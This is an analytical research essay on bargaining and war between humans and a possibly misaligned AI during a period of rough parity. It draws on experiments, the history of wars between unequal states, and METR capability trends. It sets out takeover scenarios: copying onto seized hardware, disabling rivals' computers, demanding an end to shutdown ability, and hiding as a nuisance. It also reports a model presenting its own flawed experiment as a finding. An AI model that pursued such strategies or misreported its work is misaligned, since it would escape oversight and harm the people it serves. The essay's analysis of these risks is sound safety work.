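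### First strikes and growing rivals

In the Munich experiment, the loser of a fight could start again in the next round. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) describes a game in which one side can come closer to destroying the other. In each of 12 rounds, two players earn money separately and can pay for a rocket. A player with more rockets can pay to strike, which takes away all the victim's earnings so far and 90 percent of their later earnings. If both have the same number of rockets, a strike ruins both. Striking brings the attacker no money, so the only good reason to strike is fear of the other player, or perhaps a wish to stop spending on rockets.

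In one version, a player started with half a rocket more than the other. Because players could only buy whole rockets, the two could never have equal numbers. Abbink and colleagues report that strikes became much more common. This supports the idea that parity keeps the peace, but parity here means that any attack destroys both sides, whereas in Goldstein's example it means that each side has an even chance of winning. An AI and humans with even odds in a war might still both be tempted to strike first.

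Trade also reduced the number of strikes in this game, which gives Salib and Goldstein some support. But none of the four versions combined trade with a head start, so the experiment does not show whether trade would restrain a side that already had an advantage.

The same researchers tested the commitment problem in Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*. A rising player and a declining player divide one pot of money now and an equal pot later. The rising player makes the offers, and the declining player can accept or fight for both pots. The declining player is more likely to win now than later. The most that the rising player can credibly give is the whole of the first pot, because it will have no reason to be generous once it is stronger. If *P* is the declining player's current chance of winning and *C* is its cost of fighting, measured in pots, it should therefore fight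 at once whenever

2*P* − *C* > 1.

With an 80 percent chance of winning, for example, it should fight if the cost is 0.4 pots but not if it is 0.7.

Abbink and colleagues found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, and when the players could send each other messages. But the differences were much smaller than in the theory, where players always fight on one side of the threshold and never on the other. When fighting was very expensive, preventive wars almost vanished as long as the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage. It seems reasonable to trust the commitment problem as an account of what makes war more or less likely, but not an exact threshold such as the 25-point rise in Powell's model.

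### People and language models under the same rules

A few recent experiments include AI systems as bargainers. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the colours differently, so many trades could benefit both sides, but no player knew the others' valuations. The researchers then repeated the games from the same starting positions with groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and with groups of custom programs. Each program estimated the other players' valuations and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

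With three colours of chips, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gains from trade and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, and the other copies they traded with usually accepted. The specially written programs asked for more than they offered and had many proposals rejected, yet they achieved the largest gains, 74 to 80 percent of the maximum across the versions of the game.

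These programs are probably a better stand-in for an AI that is indifferent to humans than GPT-4o is, because they had no goal except their own gain. But their success might not carry over to bargaining with people. They assumed that other players would accept any profitable trade, which was true of the other programs but often isn't true of humans. The experiment never mixed the groups, so it could not test this. It also gave all players equal power and no way to fight.

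In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain with an AI and gave one side an advantage. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants bargained over 100 points, worth 4,000 yen, in at most three stages. Player 1 made the offers in stages one and three, and Player 2 in stage two. Each stage of delay reduced Player 1's points to 60 percent of their previous value and Player 2's to 40 percent.

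The theoretical prediction comes from working backwards. In stage three, Player 1 could keep all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36. To prevent that, Player 2 would have to offer 60 points in stage two, also worth 36 after the delay. Player 2 would keep 40, worth 16, so Player 1 only needs to offer 16 at the start.

People playing as Player 1 offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI, GPT-5.4. They offered exactly half in 27 of 130 games against people, but in only 9 of 130 against an AI whose points were worth nothing to anyone. Experiments in which people bargain only with each other may therefore overstate how strongly people would favour an equal split with an AI.

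GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 games. Player 2 would get 40 points by keeping everything in stage two, so the model may have made this seemingly generous offer because it looked one stage ahead instead of two, rather than out of fairness. When it rejected an offer as Player 2, its counteroffers averaged 58 to 59 points, close to the 60 that theory predicts for that stage. If this explanation is right, a model that reasoned further ahead would open with a much lower offer.

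People accepted 86 percent of the AI's offers of less than half, about the same rate as for offers from other people. The rate rose to 98 percent when the AI's earnings might go to another participant. So people may be more willing to concede to an AI that bargains on behalf of humans than to one that seeks resources for itself.

All three language models are older than today's, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from May 2024. They also had nothing at stake. A misaligned AI bargaining for something it was trying to get might behave quite differently from a model playing a game at a researcher's request.

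### Small stakes and enforced rules

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the rules that determined how powerful each side could be, and the software enforced them. The experiments are therefore useful for testing conditional claims, such as whether people fight more when one side has a 78 percent chance of winning than when it has a 56 percent chance. They can't show which of these odds would apply to a real AI, or how quickly the odds would change. They also provide little evidence about whether the AI would keep a deal that nobody could enforce, or whether it would accept the rules of the negotiation.

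The results for weaker players probably apply better to bargaining between humans and a powerful AI than the results for stronger players do. The weaker side would still be human, but the stronger students' restraint may come from a sense of fairness that the AI lacks.

Even for humans, it is hard to say whether the laboratory results overstate or understate how often people would refuse unfair offers. People might accept an unfair offer more readily if refusing could get them killed rather than cost them a few euros. On the other hand, the Munich students knew that they might be the stronger player in the next round, which may have made a bad deal easier to accept. Humans who expected to remain the weaker side permanently might refuse more often.

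## The record of conflict between unequal states

Political scientists have data going back to the early nineteenth century on disputes in which weak states had to decide whether to give in to stronger ones. The weak states risked their territory or survival, which is far more than the few euros students can lose in a bargaining experiment.

### Whether equals fight more often

Two theories of war make opposite predictions about parity. Balance-of-power theorists expect equal states to keep the peace because, as *Power Play* summarises their view, both sides are more cautious when neither knows who would win. Power-transition theorists expect war when a challenger's power approaches or begins to exceed that of the leading state. By then the challenger is strong enough to change an international order that the leading state arranged to suit itself.

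Most researchers test these theories with an index of national capability, which measures a country's share of the world total in military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. The index therefore measures parity in resources rather than in the odds of winning.

The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* analyses data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. It estimates that a country with ten times its rival's capability has about 21 percent higher odds of starting a military confrontation in a given year than a country facing an equal. It also analyses whether a pair has a confrontation at all, regardless of which country starts it, and finds that unequal pairs have fewer.

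Both findings could be true, although the chapter treats them as contradictory because the first seems to support balance-of-power theory and the second power-transition theory. In the first analysis, the weaker country's odds of starting a confrontation fall by about 18 percent, which nearly cancels the stronger country's increase. That analysis therefore shows which country starts confrontations but gives very little evidence about whether equal pairs have more of them.

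Either way, the effect is small. In the same analysis, being neighbours multiplies the odds of starting a confrontation by about 23, while a tenfold advantage in capability multiplies them by 1.2. In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) studied the outbreak of war between all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and reached a similar conclusion. War was more likely when neither state was overwhelmingly stronger, but this ranked fifth in importance among six conditions, and being neighbours ranked first.

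Even this modest link may be a by-product of the conditions in which states formed. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, points out that neighbouring states often formed at about the same time and in similar conditions, so they tend to have similar capabilities, and the differences between them change little afterwards. Once Gibler accounted for those conditions, the link between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. Gibler found no link at all between parity and wars.

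*Gravitating toward War* raises a different problem, that large and powerful countries get into more conflicts whoever they face. If one of two equal countries grows, the resulting inequality seems to lower the risk of conflict, but that country's greater power raises it. An AI that grew from parity to dominance would have both effects.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether parity or a large imbalance is more likely to lead to military disputes. This seems to fit the bargaining models, in which each side's odds of winning determine the terms of a deal and wars have other causes.

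The record also casts some doubt on one of those causes, an advantage for attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds that wars in Europe seem to have been less frequent when military technology and organisation favoured attackers more. The nineteenth century was unusually peaceful, while the period from 1648 to 1789, which favoured defenders, had more wars. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers would have the advantage in a war between humans and AI. That advantage may do less to make war likely than their matrix implies, though a handful of historical periods cannot settle the matter.

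### How often the weak win

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of very unequal wars between 1800 and 1998, and won more often in later periods. A side with few resources may therefore have a better chance than it seems to, but the figure depends on how Arreguín-Toft classified the wars.

In this study, a state's power is its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. A war counts as very unequal if the stronger side has at least ten times the power of the weaker side. (Arreguín-Toft halves the stronger side's power to allow for its other commitments, then requires a ratio of five to one.) Because the two numbers are multiplied, a war qualifies if one side has 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as the other. Even Hirshleifer's ratio formula with *m* at 1 would have a side outnumbered by that much win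 24 percent of the time. Some of the wars were much more unequal. In Vietnam, the United States had about ten times as many people and ten times as many soldiers as North Vietnam.

Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. That makes sense if the weaker side only wants to survive as an independent state, but it would make less sense if the weaker side were humans trying to regain control from an AI.

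Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributes the defeats of strong states to the difference in what each side had at stake. Vietnamese and Algerian nationalists were fighting a total war against an occupier. They could not invade France or the United States, so for those countries the war was limited and competed with their governments' other priorities. At the peak of the ground war, less than 0.25 percent of the American population was serving in Vietnam. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 percent of French forces in Indochina, but it destroyed the French government's political ability to keep fighting. In Algeria, the French army crushed the rebels' organisation in the capital, but France still gave up the war within four years.

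Arreguín-Toft objects to Mack's theory on the grounds that strong states sometimes care a great deal about small wars. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it believed the fate of its empire depended on the sea route to India. The theory also doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly and others drag on.

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces or block their advance, while an indirect strategy, such as guerrilla warfare or the bombing of civilians, aims to break the enemy's will. If both sides choose the same kind, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage. If they choose different kinds, the weaker side can avoid the enemy's strength and prolong the war until the stronger side loses patience. Strong states won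 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, and weak states won 63 percent of the others. Wars in which the strategies differed also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

These percentages overstate how much strategy mattered. By Arreguín-Toft's counts, the two sides used different kinds of strategy in only 22 of about 170 wars. The weak therefore won about 14 of those wars and about 36 of the rest, so roughly seven in ten of their victories came in wars the theory predicts they would lose.

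### Why strong states' threats fail

Strong states can also threaten war to get what they want. According to *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), threats that demand a change in the other side's behaviour have succeeded only 35 percent of the time. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, points out that states typically make such threats against much weaker opponents, which makes the failures puzzling.

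Sechser's explanation is that a state that gives in acquires a reputation for giving in, which invites further demands. Suppose a weak state has territory worth 100 and expects to keep 60 if it resists. A stronger state demands territory worth 20. If this were the last demand, the weak state would do better to accept and keep 80. But if it expects two more like it, accepting will eventually leave it with 40, so it refuses. The stronger state could have succeeded by asking for 10, because even three such demands would leave the weak state with 70. It could also have offered something in return. Sechser argues that strong states often fail to make these adjustments because their strength makes it harder to judge how much the target fears for its reputation.

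Strength also makes a state's promises of restraint harder to believe. A threat works only if the target believes it will suffer for refusing and not for complying. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that greater power makes the threat more believable but the promise not to punish compliance less believable, unless the powerful state has a reputation for restraint. They found support for this in a survey experiment that asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, describes a closely related "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more credible makes the promise not to punish less credible.

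*Coercion, Survival, and War* gives one reason why coercion fails: accepting some demands would threaten the target's survival. An AI's demand that humans give up their ability to shut it down would pose this threat. Humans would have to trust the AI's promises just as they lost the means to enforce them, and the AI would probably have no long record of restraint.

However, a weaker state that refuses a threat can still do badly. Finland refused Soviet demands for territory in 1939, fought a war, and had to give up more than the Soviet Union had first asked for. An AI that could take what it wanted with little effort or risk might do so without making a threat.

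### The disputes that never became wars

All of these success rates come from disputes that reached a war or an explicit threat. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, notes that most studies of war once looked only at wars that happened, and that war is quite rare among all the pairs of states that could have fought. Weak states with no hope of winning often give in without a fight, so they seldom appear in the record. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from those left out.

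The following invented figures show how large the distortion could be. They cover 1,000 disputes between strong and weak states, in which the weak fight more often when their chances are better:

| Weak side's chance of winning a war | Disputes | Disputes that become wars | Weak side's wins | Wins if every dispute became a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 20 | 1 | 40 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
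| 50% | 50 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 22 | 95 |

A historian who studied only the 80 wars would find that the weak states won 27.5 percent of them, close to Arreguín-Toft's figure. If every dispute had led to war, they would have won 9.5 percent. The typical weak state in this example has a 5 percent chance of winning, less than a fifth of the rate the historian would find.

Arreguín-Toft's data probably have this problem, because they include only conflicts that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. Immediate surrenders and conquests with little bloodshed would not appear. Mack writes that resistance to European empires before the First World War, "where it existed", was quickly crushed. An AI takeover that met almost no resistance would also be missing from such a dataset.

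Selection can also make weak states look weaker than they are, because strong states may leave alone those that would be hard to defeat, and these cases never enter the record of wars. The invented example ignores this by assuming that only the weak side's prospects determine whether a dispute becomes a war. But the difficulty of winning rarely deters a state that is enormously stronger than its opponent, so the record probably does exaggerate the chances of the very weak.

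The low success rate of threats may be misleading for a similar reason. If weak states often do what a powerful neighbour wants before it threatens them, the explicit threats in the record are mostly the difficult cases. And if very unequal pairs of states fight fewer wars, some of that peace may be the result of weak states obeying strong ones.

### Whether humans would have the same protections

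Weak states that survived had help from circumstances such as distance from the enemy, the enemy's limited interest in the war, outside allies and the occupier's need for local labour. Humans facing a much stronger AI might have some of these protections at first and lose them later.

Distance protects weak states because armies become less effective far from home. It would offer humans less protection from an AI whose data centres might be next to their cities and whose software could reach any connected computer almost at once. But the AI would need some way to act in the physical world, such as robots, weapons or human helpers. If it had few of these, people in places with little modern technology might be out of its reach for years. This could keep some people alive and free without giving them any influence over what happened elsewhere.

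An AI's interest in the war would probably not be limited in the way Mack describes. France and the United States could withdraw, and their voters could force them to. An AI has no voters to grow tired of the war, though it might still decide that hunting down every last human was a poor use of its resources. Mack's explanation also requires that the weaker side cannot threaten the stronger side's survival. Humans who could still destroy data centres or cut off their electricity could threaten the AI's survival. That would give them leverage the Vietnamese never had over the United States, but also give the AI a reason to use its full strength.

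Guerrillas also rely on their enemy's restraint. Arreguín-Toft says they need somewhere to hide and a population that supports them, and they have to leave their families and farms within the enemy's reach. The Boer commanders kept fighting in 1900 partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare would show restraint only if it had another reason to, such as needing people to work for it.

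Outside allies are harder to imagine for humanity as a whole. The obvious candidate would be another AI, either one that shared human goals or one that did not want its rival to control everything. Redwood Research's proposed deals with early schemers are one way to try to recruit such an ally. But rivals do not always protect the weak from each other, and Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in the late eighteenth century. Outside allies may not be essential, since weak states without them were still three times as likely to win when the two sides used different kinds of strategy as when they used the same kind.

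An occupier's need for local cooperation can give the occupied population strong protection. According to Mack, France controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000 men. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, nearly 200,000 soldiers were not enough. If an AI depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories, a general refusal to work could hurt it similarly. In Mohseni's model, humans lose this leverage as the AI becomes independent of them.

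These protections would probably weaken together. Robots that could replace human workers would also extend the AI's physical reach, and an AI with its own supply of chips and electricity would have less reason for restraint. Humans can therefore draw the most hope from the historical record if the AI is far ahead in planning and research but still depends on human workers and faces rival AIs. They can draw very little hope from it if the AI has its own factories and no rivals, and the selection effect is a reason to discount even that little.

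Time might also work against humans. Weak states tended to win long wars because delay wore down the stronger side's will to continue. But an AI that improved itself or built more hardware during the war would grow stronger the longer humans held out.

### When humans are the stronger side

The record of weak states winning may apply better to an early conflict in which the AI has far fewer resources than humans. Goldstein's suggestion that AIs could fight something like a guerrilla war fits Arreguín-Toft's conditions quite well. An AI could hide by copying itself onto computers around the world, and people who made money from it or sympathised with it could support it. Governments would have to show restraint because their citizens rely on the same computers.

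Russia faced a similar difficulty in its war against the Murids of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859. Fighters could attack Russian columns and vanish into the forests of Chechnya, and Russia won only after it had cut down almost all of the region's forest. Destroying a scattered AI might similarly require governments to shut down much of the world's computing. The shutdown would immediately disrupt hospitals, banks and businesses, and voters might demand that it end before it had worked.

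How long people put up with a conflict with an AI would depend on what they thought was at stake. Mack's theory suggests that they would accept very heavy losses to defeat the AI if they believed it threatened their survival. A weaker AI would therefore benefit from seeming like only a nuisance. If it succeeded, it might have a real chance of winning with a small fraction of humans' resources, so the odds could be roughly even well before the two sides' resources were close to equal.

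## How long rough parity might last

How long humans and an AI would stay at rough parity depends on how fast the balance of power shifts. Nobody can measure that balance directly, but several groups now test what AI systems can do and how quickly they improve, and their results give a rough idea of how fast it might shift.

### Where present systems stand

Present AI systems probably belong to the low-power class, mostly because their capabilities are still limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities,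 and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

If today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, they could leave the low-power class just by improving. Anthropic's list of limitations to its argument includes that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

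Tests of ability are also running out of difficult tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

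The research group Epoch AI has tried giving its own work to AI. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, designed an experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs produced nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

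A model that misreads its own experiment would presumably also make serious mistakes in a conflict with humans. Such misreadings are decent evidence that current models could not reliably win one. They are weaker evidence that current models could not do great damage, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the speed of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50 percent. An AI with a two-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the AI usually works several times faster.

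*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

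The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of these tasks. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take 13 months.

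A time horizon still doesn't measure power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that software cannot score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Progress also looks slower where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

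Even within software, equal multiples of an AI's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon, if any, would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers. It is less clear still what horizon would give an AI an even chance of winning a war.

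An AI's power also depends on hardware, money, access to other computers and a way to act in the physical world. An AI with a 27-hour horizon has little more power than one with a one-hour horizon if both run on a machine their owner can reliably switch off. The doubling time is therefore at best one guess at how fast an AI's power might grow once it has the means to use its abilities.

### How long the crossing would take

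Let *R* be the AI's power divided by human power, and suppose it grows exponentially. If rough parity means an *R* between 1/3 and 3, *R* has to grow ninefold to cross this range, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17, doublings. The crossing takes about 11 months if *R* doubles every 3.6 months, and about 38 months if it doubles once a year.

Under the ratio form of the contest function with *m* at 1, an *R* between 1/3 and 3 gives the AI a 25 to 75 percent chance of winning. The table shows other ranges and rates:

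| AI's chance of winning | Range of *R* | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 2/3 to 3/2 | 1.17 | 4 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 25–75% | 1/3 to 3 | 3.17 | 11 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| 10–90% | 1/9 to 9 | 6.34 | 23 months | 44 months | 76 months |
| 1–99% | 1/99 to 99 | 13.3 | 48 months | 93 months | 159 months |

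Someone who calls an AI "moderate" if its chance of winning is between 1 and 99 percent can therefore expect the middle range to last about four times as long as someone who uses the term only for 25 to 75 percent. This difference in definition may explain part of the disagreement about how long parity would last.

How weak AI is today affects when the crossing starts but not how long it takes. At the fastest rate, an *R* of 1/100 would reach 1/3 in about 18 months, and an *R* of 1/1,000 in about 30. Either would then take another 11 months to reach 3.

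The result is also sensitive to *m*, which measures how decisive a lead in power is. If *m* is 3, the AI's chance of winning rises from 25 to 75 percent in about one doubling, which takes 4 months at the fastest rate and 13 at the slowest. If *m* is 0.5, the same rise takes 23 months at the fastest rate and 76 at the slowest. Switching between these plausible values of *m* changes the time by a factor of six, more than switching between the fastest and slowest rates in the table does.

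These estimates assume constant exponential growth, but METR's doubling times have been getting shorter. If each doubling took 20 percent less time than the one before, the 11-month crossing would take about 9 months and the 38-month crossing about 30.

Human power may grow too, because people also use AI. Suppose the AI's power doubles every 3.6 months and human power doubles every 12. The ratio *R* then doubles about every 5 months, and the crossing takes 16 months instead of 11. If human power doubles every 6 months, the crossing takes 29 months. If both grow equally fast, *R* stays constant, so parity could last indefinitely or never arrive.

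These speeds help determine whether Powell's condition for a preventive war is met. If war destroys a fifth of everything, the condition requires the AI's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points before the two sides can bargain again. From even odds, with *m* at 1, that chance would rise by 41 points in a year at the fastest rate and by 17 points at one doubling a year. If the two sides could renegotiate every month, the rise between bargains would stay below 5 points even at the fastest rate, though very patient humans might still fight because many small rises would add up.

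With one round a day, trading does not beat attacking for humans at either speed. In Salib and Goldstein's game, trading is better only if the AI would take more than 1,667 rounds on average to become overwhelming. That is about four and a half years, longer than either the 11-month or the 38-month crossing.

### Why the middle range might be short

AI may speed up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of this at Anthropic. Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted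 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Doubling the pace of overall AI progress would imply speeding up researchers' labour roughly tenfold, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve times.

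If better AI keeps making researchers faster, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

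These forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But by November, Lifland and Halstead's group judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

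Another recent measurement points to acceleration. Before developers train a model to be useful, they train it to predict text. Its loss is its average error on text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and nobody knows how a given fall in loss translates into power.

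Copying could shorten the period of rough parity even if abilities improved slowly. Training an AI takes months, but anyone with the files and enough hardware can run another copy immediately. If power is proportional to the number of copies, an AI with an *R* of 1/3 that gained control of ten times as much hardware would jump to 3.3, skipping the middle range. This is a reason to doubt that its power would grow smoothly, though the AI would have to find that hardware and keep control of it without anyone shutting it off.

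An early advantage could also end rough parity before the AI was much stronger overall. An AI that could briefly disable its rivals' computers might use that time to take control of more hardware. Humans could also shut the AI down while they still could. A war that permanently settled the outcome would end parity whatever the growth rates had been.

### Why it might be long

Automating research does not guarantee accelerating progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. METR's findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent even a doubling of speed. But such a shortage could still limit progress later, and some new algorithms may work only at larger scales. Davidson thinks the evidence "still could go either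 way". Even without continuing acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, which would cut a 38-month crossing to between 13 and 19 months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis also covered research at only one company, and factories, power stations and robots have their own bottlenecks.

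Suppose that winning a war takes both planning and physical reach, and that an AI's planning ability doubles every 3.6 months relative to humans' while its physical reach doubles every 24 months. If the two count equally and one can make up for the other, the AI's power doubles about every 6 months and the crossing takes 20 months. If the weaker of the two limits the AI's power, and physical reach is the weaker, the crossing takes 76 months. An AI that still depended on human workers would be closer to the second case.

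Measurements of ordinary work give some support to the slower figures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap were constant, ability at real work would only lag the extrapolation by about 18 or 19 months at METR's pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which suggests that ability at messy real work is also improving more slowly. If so, 3.6 months is too short a doubling time for power.

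The best-known general case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, especially where mistakes could be dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that what an AI can do to the world depends on what people allow it to control.

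This is a good reason to expect a delay between an AI's test scores and its real influence. It applies less to an AI that takes control of systems without permission, because that AI doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators. Slow adoption would still limit it, since it can't take over robot factories that nobody has built. AI companies are an exception to slow adoption, and METR found the speed-up there.

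Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement later in 2025, when they accepted, in a joint piece with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, that a much stronger kind of AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them. The main disagreement is therefore about whether such an AI is close. Progress on tasks that need judgment would be better evidence about that than another doubling on software tasks.

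Adoption may also be uneven. Hong and colleagues write that work meeting 65 percent of Epoch's criteria still needs a person to check and fix it. Epoch partly automated the making of basic charts once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. If many tasks reached this point at about the same time, organisations could quickly hand over a lot of control after years of little apparent change.

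Human defenders could also keep up by using AI they trust. Suppose each side's power comes entirely from its AI, and the defenders' AI stays a fixed number of months behind the misaligned one. *R* then stays constant, however fast both improve. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the defenders can be up to 5.7 months behind before *R* exceeds 3, compared with 19 months at one doubling a year. Faster progress therefore leaves defenders less time to check that a new model is safe before using it. The arrangement also fails if the trusted AI shares the misaligned AI's goals, which is more likely if the same company trained both in the same way.

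None of this evidence settles how long the middle range would last. The 11-month figure seems more like a fast case than a central estimate, since it applies a rate from software tasks to power as a whole. But automated research or a sudden gain in hardware could shorten the period to less than 11 months. Anyone using a model that depends on parity lasting many years has to explain what would keep the two sides' power growing at similar rates.

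### A brief range can still matter

The length of the middle range is a poor guide to its importance, because the effects of decisions made during it could last much longer. Suppose the range lasts one year, and there is a 5 percent chance that terms agreed in that year govern the next hundred years. On average, those terms would apply for five years after parity ended. Even a brief range could therefore have a high decision value, meaning that work on it would greatly improve the outcome if the range came about.

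An agreement between humans and the AI that only divides resources may not last, because the AI can demand a new division once it is stronger. An agreement to limit the AI's computing power is more likely to last if humans can enforce it, because the limit slows the growth that would otherwise undermine the agreement. A limit that held *R* at 1 would make rough parity last for as long as the limit worked, rather than 11 months.

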